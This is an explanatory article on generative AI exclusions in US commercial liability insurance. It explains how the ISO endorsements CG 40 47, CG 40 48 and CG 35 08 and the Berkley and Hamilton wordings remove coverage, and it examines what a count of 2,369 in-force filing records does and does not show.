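# Generative AI exclusions in US business insurance and the count of 2,369 records

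## How does business liability insurance work, and how does an exclusion get into a policy?

Generative AI exclusions are clauses in business insurance policies that remove coverage for harm connected with generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other content. Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Insurance Business, August 2026) that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had reviewed state insurance filings and found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force. Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer that would restore this coverage for contractors.

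A record of this kind shows that an insurer may use a clause in a particular state, but not that any customer's policy contains it. Several more steps are needed before the clause becomes part of a policy.

### What a liability policy pays for

The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard US policy covering a business's liability for harm. Much of its wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms and belongs to the data company Verisk. The CGL policy has two main liability parts.

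Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, such as when a roofer's ladder falls on a parked car or a passer-by trips over a hose and breaks a wrist. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a fixed list of wrongs that includes defamation, some invasions of privacy, and copyright infringement in an advertisement. Coverage B does not require physical harm. A typical claimant is a competitor who objects to a false statement on the company's website.

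Injury or damage can also happen after a contractor has finished a job and left. Insurers call this completed operations. Coverage A normally includes it, though ISO also has a separate form for businesses that buy only this protection. The usual CGL policy works on an "occurrence" basis, which means that the policy in force when the injury happens applies, regardless of when the work was done. If a deck finished in 2025 collapses in 2027, the builder must rely on the 2027 policy, including any exclusions the insurer has added by then.

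A CGL policy generally doesn't cover the cost of redoing a contractor's own bad workmanship, or money that a client loses through a mistaken estimate when nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. An AI exclusion doesn't reduce coverage for claims that the policy would not have paid anyway.

Virginia CLE's *Commercial General Liability Policies* (2019), a chapter in a construction law deskbook, describes two duties that an insurer owes its customer under the policy. The duty to defend requires the insurer to defend the customer against a suit that alleges facts the policy may cover. The duty to indemnify requires it to pay damages that the customer legally owes and to which the insurance applies. The duty to defend is much broader. In Virginia, it arises even if only some of the facts alleged in the complaint would, if proved, fall within the covered risk. An insurer may therefore have to hire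 lawyers for a case in which it ends up paying no damages. That defense can be worth as much to a small firm as the payment of damages, because a suit costs money even when the firm wins. If an exclusion clearly covers everything in the complaint, the insurer doesn't have to provide a defense or pay damages.

### The policies around it

Every CGL policy has a limit, and many businesses buy umbrella or excess policies that pay above it. An excess policy usually follows the terms of the policy beneath it, while an umbrella may also cover some claims that the lower policy doesn't. The exclusions in either can differ from those in the CGL policy. Suppose a contractor has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and a $5 million umbrella, and a court orders it to pay $3 million. If only the umbrella has an AI exclusion and the exclusion applies, the CGL insurer pays $1 million and the contractor owes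 the other $2 million.

Smaller firms often buy liability coverage in a bundle. A commercial package policy combines commercial general liability (CGL) coverage with other coverage, such as property insurance, in one contract. A businessowners policy is a ready-made version. ISO (2025) describes it as a self-contained package of property and liability coverage for small and midsize "Main Street" businesses, with optional endorsements that let an insurer tailor it.

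Errors and omissions (E&O) policies pay for financial loss that mistakes in professional work or advice cause to a client, which a CGL policy largely does not cover. For example, an engineer would turn to E&O coverage if a faulty calculation forced a costly redesign but caused no physical damage.

### From a draft form to one customer's policy

Insurers usually exclude a new risk by endorsement, a form attached to a policy that changes its terms. For a standard form, the process begins at ISO. According to Verisk's *2025 Year in Review*, panels of participating insurers comment on draft wording, and Verisk makes some drafts available early in a collection called the Forms Incubator, including drafts it has no plans to file. In 2025 Verisk submitted about 2,000 filings and revised or introduced more than 780 policy forms. It expected to file a generative AI exclusion for the businessowners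 program in the second half of 2026.

The generative AI exclusions belong to the January 2026 edition of ISO's general liability forms. PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication, lists a July 17, 2025 circular to insurers in which ISO announced the revision, with a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026. ISO cautioned that it was not yet implementing the filing and that California had not yet approved it. A later list from PropertyCasualty360 (2025) shows that on August 5 ISO supplied final copies of the endorsements and again warned that it was not announcing implementation in any state. On October 30, Texas accepted a rule that ISO had written to accompany the endorsements, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's register of filings. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, the national association of independent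 insurance agents, told members to expect insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly.

ISO sells no insurance, and its forms don't affect customers until an insurer decides to use them. How an insurer adopts a form depends on the state. In Oregon, under the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Rating organization form adoption*, an insurer that has authorized ISO to file on its behalf adopts ISO's approved forms automatically and need not notify the state. It makes a filing if it wants to refuse a form, delay it or add its own wording. In Washington, by contrast, the Washington Administrative Code's *Advisory organization rules* (2008) require an insurer to make its own filing to use approved ISO forms, with a statement that it intends to use them, ISO's filing number and copies of the forms. An insurer that adopts the same ISO form in both states can therefore have a filing in Washington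 and none in Oregon, where a filing might even mean that it refused the form. An insurer can also draft its own exclusion, which it must file itself wherever the state requires a filing.

Insurers submit most such filings to state regulators through SERFF, the System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing. Florida has its own system, I-File. Trades Coverage took its records from both.

How regulators handle a filing also varies by state. *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a state-by-state chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), lists three filing methods. Some states exempt commercial policies from filing.

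| Method | When the insurer may use a form | Examples for commercial policies, as of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the state approves it, or in many states after a set period without a refusal | New York: 30 days without disapproval is enough. North Carolina: 90 days |
| File and use | After filing it, sometimes with a waiting period; the state can still disapprove it later | Ohio: no waiting period listed. Maryland: 30 working days |
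| Use and file | At once, with a filing to follow | Missouri: within 10 days. Indiana: within 30 days |
| Exempt | Without filing it | South Dakota; Massachusetts, for insurance issued to a business |

About thirty states use prior approval for commercial forms. Even in these states, a regulator may not have examined an approved exclusion closely, because many have a "deemer" provision, under which a form counts as approved if the regulator does not refuse it within a set number of days. Regulators also have many forms to review. In its 2021 fiscal year, the Texas Department of Insurance reviewed 4,013 policy form filings containing 24,918 individual forms. The rules are looser for some big customers. Pennsylvania does not require prior approval of forms for "large commercial risks", and Virginia exempts them from filing.

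Once a form has taken effect in a state, the insurer may use it there but doesn't have to. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* compares a filed form to a "back-pocket tool" and gives reasons why an insurer might file one that it has no immediate plan to use. The insurer may want the option ready in case a risk grows, or it may want to start the regulator's review early because some states take longer than others. Underwriters, the staff who decide which customers to accept and on what terms, then apply the form case by case, perhaps only to accounts that they think are especially risky. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers appreciate the "additional underwriting flexibility".

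Insurers usually add an exclusion at renewal, since most commercial policies run for a year. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that policyholders may have the most influence at this point, through what they buy and what they negotiate. But they first have to notice the exclusion, which may appear as one more form number and edition date among the endorsements listed in the policy. Big “I” advises agents to read every form they do not recognize and compare it with the previous version. To explain the 2025 changes, ISO wrote a sample notice that insurers can adapt for their customers.

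An exclusion attached to a policy has no practical effect until a claim arrives. The insurer then compares the complaint with the policy. If it concludes that the exclusion applies to the whole suit, it can refuse both to defend the customer and to pay the claim. If it is unsure, it will often defend the customer while reserving the right to refuse payment later. A customer who disagrees can sue, and a court then interprets the policy.

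### Insurers that do not file their forms

The filing rules apply to admitted insurers. An admitted insurer holds a certificate of authority from the state and is fully subject to its laws, and the state's guaranty fund gives its policyholders at least some protection (NAIC, *State Licensing Handbook*, 2025). A guaranty fund pays claims that a failed insurer can't, normally up to a cap, using money it raises from the state's other insurers.

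Surplus lines insurers, also called nonadmitted insurers, have only limited authority to operate in a state and face much less regulation. They generally do not file their policy forms. They cover risks with unusual characteristics, risks that need very high limits, and unique risks for which admitted insurers have no filed form or rate, according to *What is Surplus Lines* from WSIA, the market's trade association. This freedom lets them quickly write coverage for a new kind of loss or exclude it.

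In exchange, the customer gives up guaranty association coverage if the insurer becomes insolvent. NCIGF's *2024 Summary of Surplus Lines Associations* (2024), from the guaranty funds' national body, describes the warning that buyers receive about this. In California, the buyer must sign a statement acknowledging it, according to the Surplus Line Association of California. Before placing the risk, the broker must also make sure that admitted insurers do not generally offer the insurance and, with some exemptions, document the search in an affidavit.

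The August 2026 count covered only admitted insurers' filings, not surplus lines policies, so Rosanes thought the use of exclusions was likely wider than the count showed. The finding about replacement coverage has the same limit, because a surplus lines insurer might sell such coverage even if no admitted insurer does.

### Silent AI coverage

Most of the policies that these exclusions would change have never mentioned AI. Such a policy may still pay for an AI-related loss because it doesn't exclude one, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI" coverage. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm article, uses the term mainly for cyber policies and technology companies' E&O policies, and McMullin makes the same point about traditional liability policies. The term follows "silent cyber", the older name for computer-related losses that general policies covered by default until insurers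 excluded them and sold separate cyber insurance. Under affirmative AI coverage, by contrast, the insurer expressly agrees to pay for specified AI-related losses.

A policy that doesn't mention AI gives the customer less assurance than one that expressly covers it. A claim involving AI must still fit Coverage A, Coverage B or another coverage the customer has bought, and the ordinary exclusions still apply. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow this silent coverage through revised base forms, tighter definitions and application questions, so a customer can't assume it remains just because the policy has no AI endorsement.

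When a policy is silent on AI, the use of AI rarely affects coverage. Fenwick says coverage typically depends on the characterization of the claim. If a company publishes a false statement about a competitor, for example, the insurer handles a defamation claim whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the statement. If the policy has a generative AI exclusion, the insurer has a reason to ask whether AI wrote it.

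## What does the figure of 2,369 count?

Trades Coverage looked at generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed with state regulators through July 31, 2026. It identified 4,078 "state-level records" in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 of these were already in force. There had been none in mid-2025. The figures come from an August 25 press report by Rosanes, which doesn't define "record" or "in force" or explain how Trades Coverage searched the filings. Readers have to infer what the terms probably mean from how insurers file their forms.

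| Part of the count | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 4,078 | 100% |
| In force | 2,369 | 58% |
| Not in force | 1,709 | 42% |
| In lines that contractors and small businesses commonly carry | 3,955 | 97% |
| In other lines | 123 | 3% |

"In force" most likely means that the exclusion has taken effect in the state, so the insurer may add it to policies there. Of the other 1,709 records, some were probably waiting for a regulator's decision. Others may have had a later effective date, since an insurer might get approval in June for a form it plans to use from October. If the 1,709 also include filings that a regulator refused or an insurer withdrew, those will never take effect. But if nearly all of them were waiting for a decision or an effective date, the number in force could grow by about 70% without any new filing.

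The figure of 2,369 is not a count of approvals, because a form can be in force without a regulator's approval. According to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Form Filing Checklist* (2024), forms for E&O and various other commercial lines are subject to prior approval, but an insurer may submit them as "informational" filings instead. File-and-use states such as Ohio don't require approval beforehand.

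The 3,955 records in the contractor lines cover CGL, umbrella and excess, commercial package, businessowners and E&O policies. Restaurants, shops and consultants buy these policies too, so the 97% share is not evidence that insurers are singling out contractors. The high share is unsurprising because ISO wrote its exclusions for general liability insurance. Rosanes gives one total for all these lines, so the number for CGL alone is unknown. He also doesn't say how many of the 3,955 are in force, but at least 2,246 must be, because 2,369 records are in force overall and only 123 records lie outside these lines.

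The count starts at zero because ISO published its six forms in July 2025 and insurers began filing them a month later. Before that, an insurer that wanted to exclude generative AI would have had to write its own form, since there was no standard one. Monthly "supporting filings" peaked at 413 in February 2026, soon after ISO's proposed effective date for the forms. When McMullin described an "AI exclusion boom" to Insurance Journal in July, the total was still growing, but more slowly than in February.

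### Records, filings and policies

The peak of 413 is a number of filings, while the total of 4,078 is a number of records. A filing is one submission to a regulator. It can contain several forms, and an insurance group can often make one filing for several of its companies, so one filing might produce several records. Some insurers also submit a form and the rule for using it separately, so two filings might produce only one record. Although 413 is about 10% of 4,078, this doesn't mean that a tenth of the records date from February.

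The term "state-level" suggests that an exclusion filed in ten states counts at least ten times. It does not specify whether Trades Coverage also counted each company and each type of policy separately, which could greatly change the total.

Imagine an insurance group that owns six insurance companies. (Large groups often own several, for instance so that they can offer different prices to different kinds of customers.) All six companies sell CGL, umbrella and businessowners policies in 40 states, and the group files a generative AI exclusion for every one of these combinations. The number of records depends on the rule for counting them:

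| What counts as one record | Calculation | Records from this group |
|---|---|---|
| The group's exclusion in one state | 40 | 40 |
| The exclusion for one type of policy in one state | 40 × 3 | 120 |
| One company's exclusion in one state | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| One company's exclusion for one type of policy in one state | 40 × 6 × 3 | 720 |

Suppose that all these exclusions take effect, but the group tells its underwriters not to use them until it has seen some AI-related claims. The group then has up to 720 records in force, and none of its customers has lost coverage. If Trades Coverage used the last rule in the table, three groups like this one would account for 2,160 records, or 91% of the 2,369 in force. The 2,369 records could come from a handful of large groups that file almost everywhere or from hundreds of smaller insurers.

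A single record can affect many policies. For example, a company might sell only businessowners policies, only in Ohio, to 30,000 customers, and add an exclusion to every policy at renewal starting March 1. If renewals fall evenly across the year, 2,500 customers would receive the exclusion each month. It would be on 12,500 policies by July 31 and on all 30,000 by the following March. Throughout this period, the company would contribute one record to the count.

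The number of policies with an exclusion could therefore be far below or far above 2,369. The number of records could also rise without a similar rise in the use of exclusions, and Insurance Journal reported that the extent of use may not become clear until policies renew.

The count is better evidence that insurers are preparing to use exclusions. Filing takes work, and insurers probably would not have generated 4,078 records within about a year unless they wanted the exclusion available. Some may have filed only to have that option, at least for now.

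### How the figure changed in retelling

Three weeks after the first article, Rosanes (2026) mentioned the count again as background in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. This article was mainly about a white paper on AI in workplace safety by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells software for investigating incidents.

The headline goes well beyond the August figures. It refers to policies, but Trades Coverage counted records, which covered umbrella, E&O and other policies as well as CGL policies. "Already on" also means that insurers have attached the exclusion to customers' policies, whereas a record in force means only that they may do so. The August headline was worded more carefully: the exclusion "may already be on" a contractor's policy. In the body of the September article, Rosanes still used the correct unit, "records already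 in force".

The headline could still be true. A single large insurer that added the exclusion at every renewal could put it on thousands of policies within weeks. But confirming the headline would require data on issued policies, and the Trades Coverage figures come from filings.

Rosanes also changed a smaller detail in the September article, writing that the 2,369 records in force were spread across 49 states. In the August article, the 49 states and the District of Columbia were where Trades Coverage had found any of the 4,078 records. Both statements are correct if each of those states had at least one record in force by July 31, but the August article doesn't establish that. A state where every insurer was still waiting for approval would belong only in the August count.

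LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, wrote on July 1 that insurers in all 50 states had "won approval" to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Trades Coverage, whose data ran to the end of July, found no record in Minnesota. The two accounts might be compatible if Minnesota had accepted ISO's own filing but no insurer had yet filed to use the forms there, though this is a guess. Some states let insurers use commercial forms without approval, so "won approval" is inaccurate for those states.

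### What the count may miss

Rosanes doesn't explain why Minnesota has no records. He concludes that brokers can't use a customer's location to rule out an exclusion, and this seems right even for Minnesota. A Wisconsin contractor working on a site in Minnesota will normally have a policy issued in Wisconsin, with forms filed there. A Minnesota business may also have a surplus lines policy, which the review did not cover. And if Minnesota has automatic adoption, as Oregon does, some insurers could use the exclusion there without filing it themselves.

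The presence of records in the other 49 states is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because one record from one small insurer is enough to put a state on the list. The average is about 82 records for each of the 49 states and the District of Columbia, but without a breakdown by state, nobody can tell whether the records are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places.

Even a breakdown by state would be hard to interpret, because the states' filing rules differ so much. Oregon and South Dakota might have few records even if insurers there used the exclusions heavily, because Oregon has automatic adoption and South Dakota exempts commercial policies. In use-and-file states such as Missouri and Indiana, a few exclusions may have been on policies by July 31 without appearing in the data.

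The largest omission is probably surplus lines insurance, which a search of state filings can't measure. Big “I” noted in its article about the ISO forms that some surplus lines insurers were already using AI exclusions. The zero for mid-2025 therefore applies only to the filings that Trades Coverage searched.

Trades Coverage may also have missed some exclusions that admitted insurers wrote themselves. Insuraviews separately reviewed 2026 filings, and Big “I” reported its presenters as saying that not all insurers rely on Verisk's definition of generative AI. They said insurers increasingly write their own definitions into the policy and include large language models, image generators and autonomous agents. A search for ISO's form numbers alone would not find these exclusions. A search for the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" would find more of them, but it could miss a broader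 exclusion for "artificial intelligence" or one clause in a long technology exclusion.

The review appears to have included some insurers' own wordings. Its contractor lines include businessowners policies, and Verisk expected to file its generative AI exclusion for those policies only in the second half of 2026. Most businessowners records from before then would have to come from text that insurers wrote or adapted themselves. Rosanes also warned that any policy renewed since August 2025 might have either an ISO form or an insurer's own equivalent. For autumn 2025, the insurer's own equivalent is much more likely because, as Rosanes wrote in September, insurers could attach the main ISO exclusion only from January 2026.

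Some parts of the count could also be too high. A careless search would count an Oregon filing that refuses or delays an ISO exclusion as an adoption. An insurer that files an exclusion and later revises it might have two records for one exclusion. Trades Coverage may have removed such cases, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

### Who made the count

Trades Coverage is an online marketplace where contractors can ask for insurance quotes. According to Trades Coverage's *Get free contractor insurance quotes from 400+ carriers*, Switchboard Risk Technologies operates it as a licensed insurance producer, meaning an agent or broker with a state license to sell insurance. The marketplace lists insurers including Travelers, Chubb and The Hartford. It collects details about a contractor's work, passes them to insurers and shows the contractor their offers. It does not write, price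 or issue policies, or handle claims.

This gives the firm a commercial interest in the subject. Producers usually earn a commission on the policies they sell, and a contractor who learns that a renewal may remove coverage has a reason to look for another quote. Trades Coverage has licensed staff who help customers read their options, and it advises them on its website to compare exclusions as well as prices. But it also relies on insurers, including some that have filed AI exclusions, to supply the policies it sells, so it has a reason to treat them fairly. Its work also gives it practical knowledge of the forms.

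The firm's commercial interest probably matters more to how it presented the results than to the totals. Trades Coverage sells to contractors, and the review grouped the records by the policies that contractors carry. The same figures could have introduced an article about restaurants or software companies.

Other researchers could check the totals because many states let the public search SERFF filings online, and Florida has its own public search. They would need to know which search terms Trades Coverage used, whether it counted companies or groups, and how it treated withdrawn filings. Otherwise they could search the same filings correctly and still get a different number.

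## What do the standard exclusions say, and what do they remove?

ISO wrote three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance: CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. A policy's list of forms shows each number followed by "01 26", the edition date (January 2026). All three forms define generative AI identically and require the same link between the AI and the harm, but they remove different coverage. Depending on which form the insurer filed, a record in the Trades Coverage count might represent a clause that removes coverage for injuries on a building site, or one that removes little more than coverage for defamation and advertising claims.

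### The three general liability forms

CG 40 47 removes the most coverage. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed its full text in an October analysis, and it is only a few lines long. The form excludes any bodily injury or property damage under Coverage A, and any personal and advertising injury under Coverage B, "arising out of" generative AI, and it defines that term. It has no exceptions and sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to the harm. Whether a small contribution is enough depends on how courts read "arising out of".

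ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence (Coverage B Only)* (2025), form CG 40 48, applies only to Coverage B and leaves Coverage A unchanged. If a roofing company used a chatbot to write its web pages, and one page falsely accused a competitor of using banned materials, the company's insurer could refuse the defamation claim. If the same chatbot gave the company a wrong figure for the load a roof can bear, and the roof collapsed, CG 40 48 would not affect the claim. Rosanes described this form as removing "advertising injury only", which slightly understates it, because Coverage B also includes wrongs that need not involve advertising, such as false arrest and wrongful eviction.

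CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage in the same words as CG 40 47, but it modifies a different policy. According to the heading of ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that policy is the "Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part", the separate form for businesses that buy only protection against harm from their products or finished work.

| Form | Insurance it changes | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI | What it leaves covered |
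|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL policy | Coverage A and Coverage B | Claims with no link to generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | CGL policy | Coverage B | All of Coverage A, including completed operations, and Coverage B claims with no link to generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products/completed operations coverage | Bodily injury and property damage | Claims with no link to generative AI; it does not change the business's CGL policy, if it has one |

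PropertyCasualty360 gives two explanations of the forms' purpose that are hard to reconcile. It says that ISO's general liability products are not written with harm from generative AI in mind, and that the exclusions clarify this. But it also says that adding any of the exclusions will generally reduce coverage, because nothing specifically excluded such harm before. The second explanation fits the policy better, because a policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for an AI-related injury.

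### Completed operations in an ordinary CGL policy

In August, Rosanes wrote that CG 35 08 "targets completed operations", and he described it similarly in September. A contractor could easily conclude that its completed-operations coverage is safe if the policy doesn't include CG 35 08.

CG 40 47 removes completed-operations coverage for AI-related bodily injury and property damage, even without CG 35 08. Most contractors have a CGL policy, where completed operations is part of Coverage A, and CG 40 47 applies to Coverage A with no exception for finished work. CG 35 08 applies instead to the products/completed operations coverage part, Verisk told the trade publication Claims Journal in an article that Carrier Management reprinted. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) says it applies "exclusively" there.

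For example, a builder asks a chatbot what size joists a deck needs, gets a wrong answer and uses it. The deck collapses two years after the builder has left. If the policy in force when the deck collapses includes CG 40 47, the insurer can invoke that exclusion. If the policy has only CG 40 48, the builder still has coverage.

None of the three forms removes only completed operations from a CGL policy, so an insurer that wanted to do this would need its own wording. If it attached CG 35 08 to a CGL policy by mistake, the customer could argue that the form changes nothing, because the policy does not contain the coverage part named in the form's heading. The insurer might reply that a court should give every form in the policy some effect.

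### The other three ISO forms

Rosanes reported that ISO published six forms in July 2025, but he described only these three. The other three are most likely for umbrella and excess policies.

ISO revised its umbrella forms at almost the same time as its general liability forms. It announced the umbrella changes on July 28, 2025, with the same proposed effective date of January 1, 2026, according to a list of ISO's circulars from PropertyCasualty360 (2025). ISO supplied final copies of both sets of endorsements on August 5, according to a later PropertyCasualty360 list. Verisk wrote that it had based the umbrella update partly on the general liability changes, and that generative AI endorsements had been filed for several lines of insurance during 2025. Those lines don't appear to include businessowners and farm policies, since Verisk was still planning their generative AI exclusions for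 2026.

ISO has matched umbrella and excess endorsements to new CGL endorsements before, as it did with many of the large group it introduced in 2019 (PropertyCasualty360, 2019). Insurers have found wording for these policies, since Big “I” reported that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the filings Insuraviews reviewed were for umbrella and excess liability, though some of these may be insurers' own forms.

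ISO's umbrella policy has a Coverage A and a Coverage B, much like the CGL policy. The three forms might be an umbrella exclusion for both coverages, another for Coverage B only, and a third for excess policies, but this is more of a guess.

### What counts as generative AI

ISO defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and has "the ability to create content or responses". It gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the list is open-ended. Verisk told Big “I” that it based the definition on existing ones from government sources and the NAIC.

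To fit this definition, a tool must have learned from data, which leaves out much ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and programs that apply fixed engineering formulas. The tool must also be able to create "content or responses", a much less clear requirement because ISO defines neither word. If every output is a "response", the definition includes nearly all machine learning and the word "generative" adds nothing. If a response has to resemble the listed examples, the definition is close to the everyday meaning of generative AI. Big “I” explains that meaning by saying that generative AI creates new content, while other AI processes data and makes decisions.

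The law firm Cohen Seglias warns in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, written for the construction industry, that the exclusion may be broad enough to bar claims involving any aspect of AI. In *What construction companies should know*, the large insurance broker Gallagher similarly connects CG 40 47 with the AI tools that builders use for estimating, scheduling, safety and design coordination. Some of these tools are plainly generative, but others may not be.

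A chatbot that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, clearly meets the definition. An older website chatbot that picks from prewritten answers probably doesn't, because nobody trained it on data.

An **image generator** is also a clear case. If a remodeling company uses one to make a picture for an advertisement, and a photographer sues over its resemblance to her work, both CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 could apply.

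A takeoff is a list of the quantities a job needs, such as meters of pipe or numbers of doors, which an estimator measures from the drawings. Takeoff software that only helps a person trace lines on a screen is outside the definition of generative AI. Many newer tools use a trained model to find the walls and count the doors, and it is arguable whether the definition covers them. The insurer would say that the list of quantities is a response to the drawing, while the customer would say that the model measured what was already there and created nothing.

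The answer may depend on the model inside the tool, since the definition refers to what a system can do, not what it did on a given job. A narrow image-recognition model can only label and count, but a general model that reads drawings can usually also write text, so it can create content even if the contractor uses it only to count doors. Two takeoff tools could produce identical lists even though only one meets the definition, and the contractor might not know which kind it had bought.

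Suppose a predictive scheduling model, trained on past projects, estimates a 70% chance that the concrete will arrive late. ISO's examples do not include predictions, and a probability is not much like text or an image. The customer probably has the better argument, though the insurer could argue that the estimate is one of the "responses" in the definition. A tool that writes a whole construction schedule fits the definition better. Cohen Seglias lists an erroneous project schedule among the AI errors that could lead to an accident and then to a denied claim.

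A language model that steers a robot is generative AI, so it meets the exclusion's definition. The exclusion can apply when a robot arm breaks someone's wrist, because ISO doesn't require that anyone read or see the "content". The injury only has to arise out of the system. That depends on the cause, and the insurer has a much stronger case if the model gave a bad instruction than if a hydraulic line burst. If the robot uses a trained controller that produces only motor commands, the definition is arguable, because it is unclear whether a movement is a "response".

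**Office software with a built-in assistant.** Word processors now often include an assistant that can draft or summarize text. It is more natural to treat only the assistant as generative AI and the rest as ordinary software. A court would be unlikely to count the whole package as one "system", because then even a letter that an employee typed by hand would come from a system with the ability to create content. If only the assistant counts, the exclusion clearly applies to a safety notice that the assistant drafted with a dangerous mistake. Whether it applies is arguable if the assistant only reworded one sentence, and it shouldn't apply if nobody used the assistant. It may be difficult to prove months later which of these happened.

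The definition may also leave out some losses that worry insurers. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. But if the system only sorts good parts from bad ones, it classifies images rather than creating them, so the manufacturer could reasonably argue that ISO's exclusion does not apply.

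### Whose AI it is

ISO's forms do not distinguish between AI that a business developed and AI that it obtained from a third party. Lathrop GPM, the law firm where McMullin is a partner, makes this point about Coverage B claims. A small firm that has never built software can therefore lose coverage because of an AI feature in a product it subscribes to.

The wording doesn't require that the customer used AI. Suppose a general contractor bans AI on its jobs but hires an engineer who uses a chatbot for a load calculation without telling anyone. A ceiling falls, and an injured tenant sues the contractor. The injury may have arisen out of generative AI, and CG 40 47 has no exception for a customer who didn't know. The contractor could argue that it never expected to lose coverage over the engineer's undisclosed use of AI, but little in the text supports that argument.

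### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, introduced a much longer AI exclusion in 2025 for directors and officers (D&O), E&O, and fiduciary liability policies. D&O insurance covers claims about how a company's leaders ran it, and fiduciary liability insurance covers claims about how a company managed its employee benefit plans. Articles about AI exclusions often mention this one alongside the ISO forms, which apply to other kinds of policy. Berkley's exclusion could remove coverage for a design-error claim from a contractor's E&O policy, but it would not remove coverage for a bodily injury claim from the same contractor's CGL policy.

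Fehling, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, printed the full text. It removes coverage for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" four kinds of matter:

- the actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity"
- statements the customer makes about AI, such as descriptions of its business plans or of the risks it faces from AI
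- violations of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about it
- demands or legal requirements that the company investigate or respond to the effects of AI

Berkley's examples of AI use include failing to detect content that a third party made with AI, inadequate staff training about AI, and promises made by a customer service chatbot. Under the first example, an accounting firm could lose its E&O coverage without using any AI itself if it pays a forged invoice from a client's funds and the forger used AI to make it.

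The second item on the list has no counterpart in ISO's forms. Fehling and colleagues expect Berkley to apply the exclusion first to "AI washing" suits, in which shareholders allege that a company misled them about its AI. Such a suit might arise because the company had hardly any AI.

Berkley's definition is also broader than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it lists predictions, recommendations and decisions among those outputs. Whether the scheduling model counts as AI under ISO's definition is debatable, but it almost certainly does under Berkley's, as does the vision system on Lyons's production line.

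Fehling and colleagues say the definition is open to many interpretations and that perhaps only the most sophisticated AI engineers can understand it. They point out that the brokers who sell policies, the risk managers who buy them and the judges who decide disputes are not trained to understand how an AI system works. Their firm, Hunton, represents policyholders, who benefit when a court finds an exclusion unclear, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. The definition may be hard to apply in borderline cases, but it will be clear whether most products sold as AI meet it.

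Fenwick reports that several insurers, not just Berkley, have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in management liability policies, including those that cover employees' claims of discrimination. ISO wrote its CG forms for general liability insurance, so some of the E&O records in the Trades Coverage count probably come from this kind of wording instead.

### Wordings from other insurers

Policyholder Pulse, a law blog, quotes an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group, a Bermuda-based insurer. It excludes claims based on or arising out of the use of generative AI, as well as claims "in any way involving" such use. That last phrase is broader than anything in ISO's forms. On its face, it would apply to a claim in which AI played some part without causing the harm. Hamilton's definition of generative AI is narrower than ISO's in one respect, because it refers to systems that produce text,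 imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. A model that runs in the background without a prompt is therefore more likely to fall outside it. The definition names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples, but such lists can quickly become outdated, and Google renamed Bard in early 2024.

Applied to the same tools, the three definitions give different results:

| Tool | ISO | Berkley | Hamilton |
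|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot running on a language model | Included | Included | Included |
| Image generator | Included | Included | Included |
| Takeoff tool with a trained image-recognition model | Arguable | Almost certainly included | Probably not included |
| Predictive scheduling model | Arguable, probably not included | Almost certainly included | Probably not included |
| Robot steered by a language model | Included | Included | Arguable, if no user gives it a prompt |
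| Assistant built into office software | Included | Included | Included when a user prompts it |

Some exclusions apply only to the insured's own use of AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI "by the insured". Their law firm, Haynes Boone, says the text comes from an actual policy but does not name the insurer. The exclusion refers to a "wrongful act", a term from professional and management liability insurance, so the policy was probably not a CGL policy.

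Dubose and Van Houten call the language very broad, and it is for a business that uses AI. But the last three words could give a defense to the general contractor whose engineer secretly used a chatbot, provided the engineer is not also an insured under the policy. ISO's form requires a closer link between the AI and the harm, but it would not give that contractor this defense. Because the exclusion covers "alleged" use, an insurer might rely on it as soon as a complaint mentions AI, even if the policyholder denies using it. The exclusion also expressly applies to defense costs.

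Customers can try to change these terms. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, advice to policyholders from the law firm Jones Day, suggests asking the insurer to delete phrases such as "in any way involving", define "use", and add exceptions for incidental use of AI or for bodily injury and property damage. For a CGL policy, ISO's CG 40 48 is close to that last exception. Replacing CG 40 47 with it restores the whole of Coverage A, and an insurer that has both forms in force in the state can make the change without drafting or filing anything new.

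## Which insurers have filed, what have regulators decided, and are the exclusions in use?

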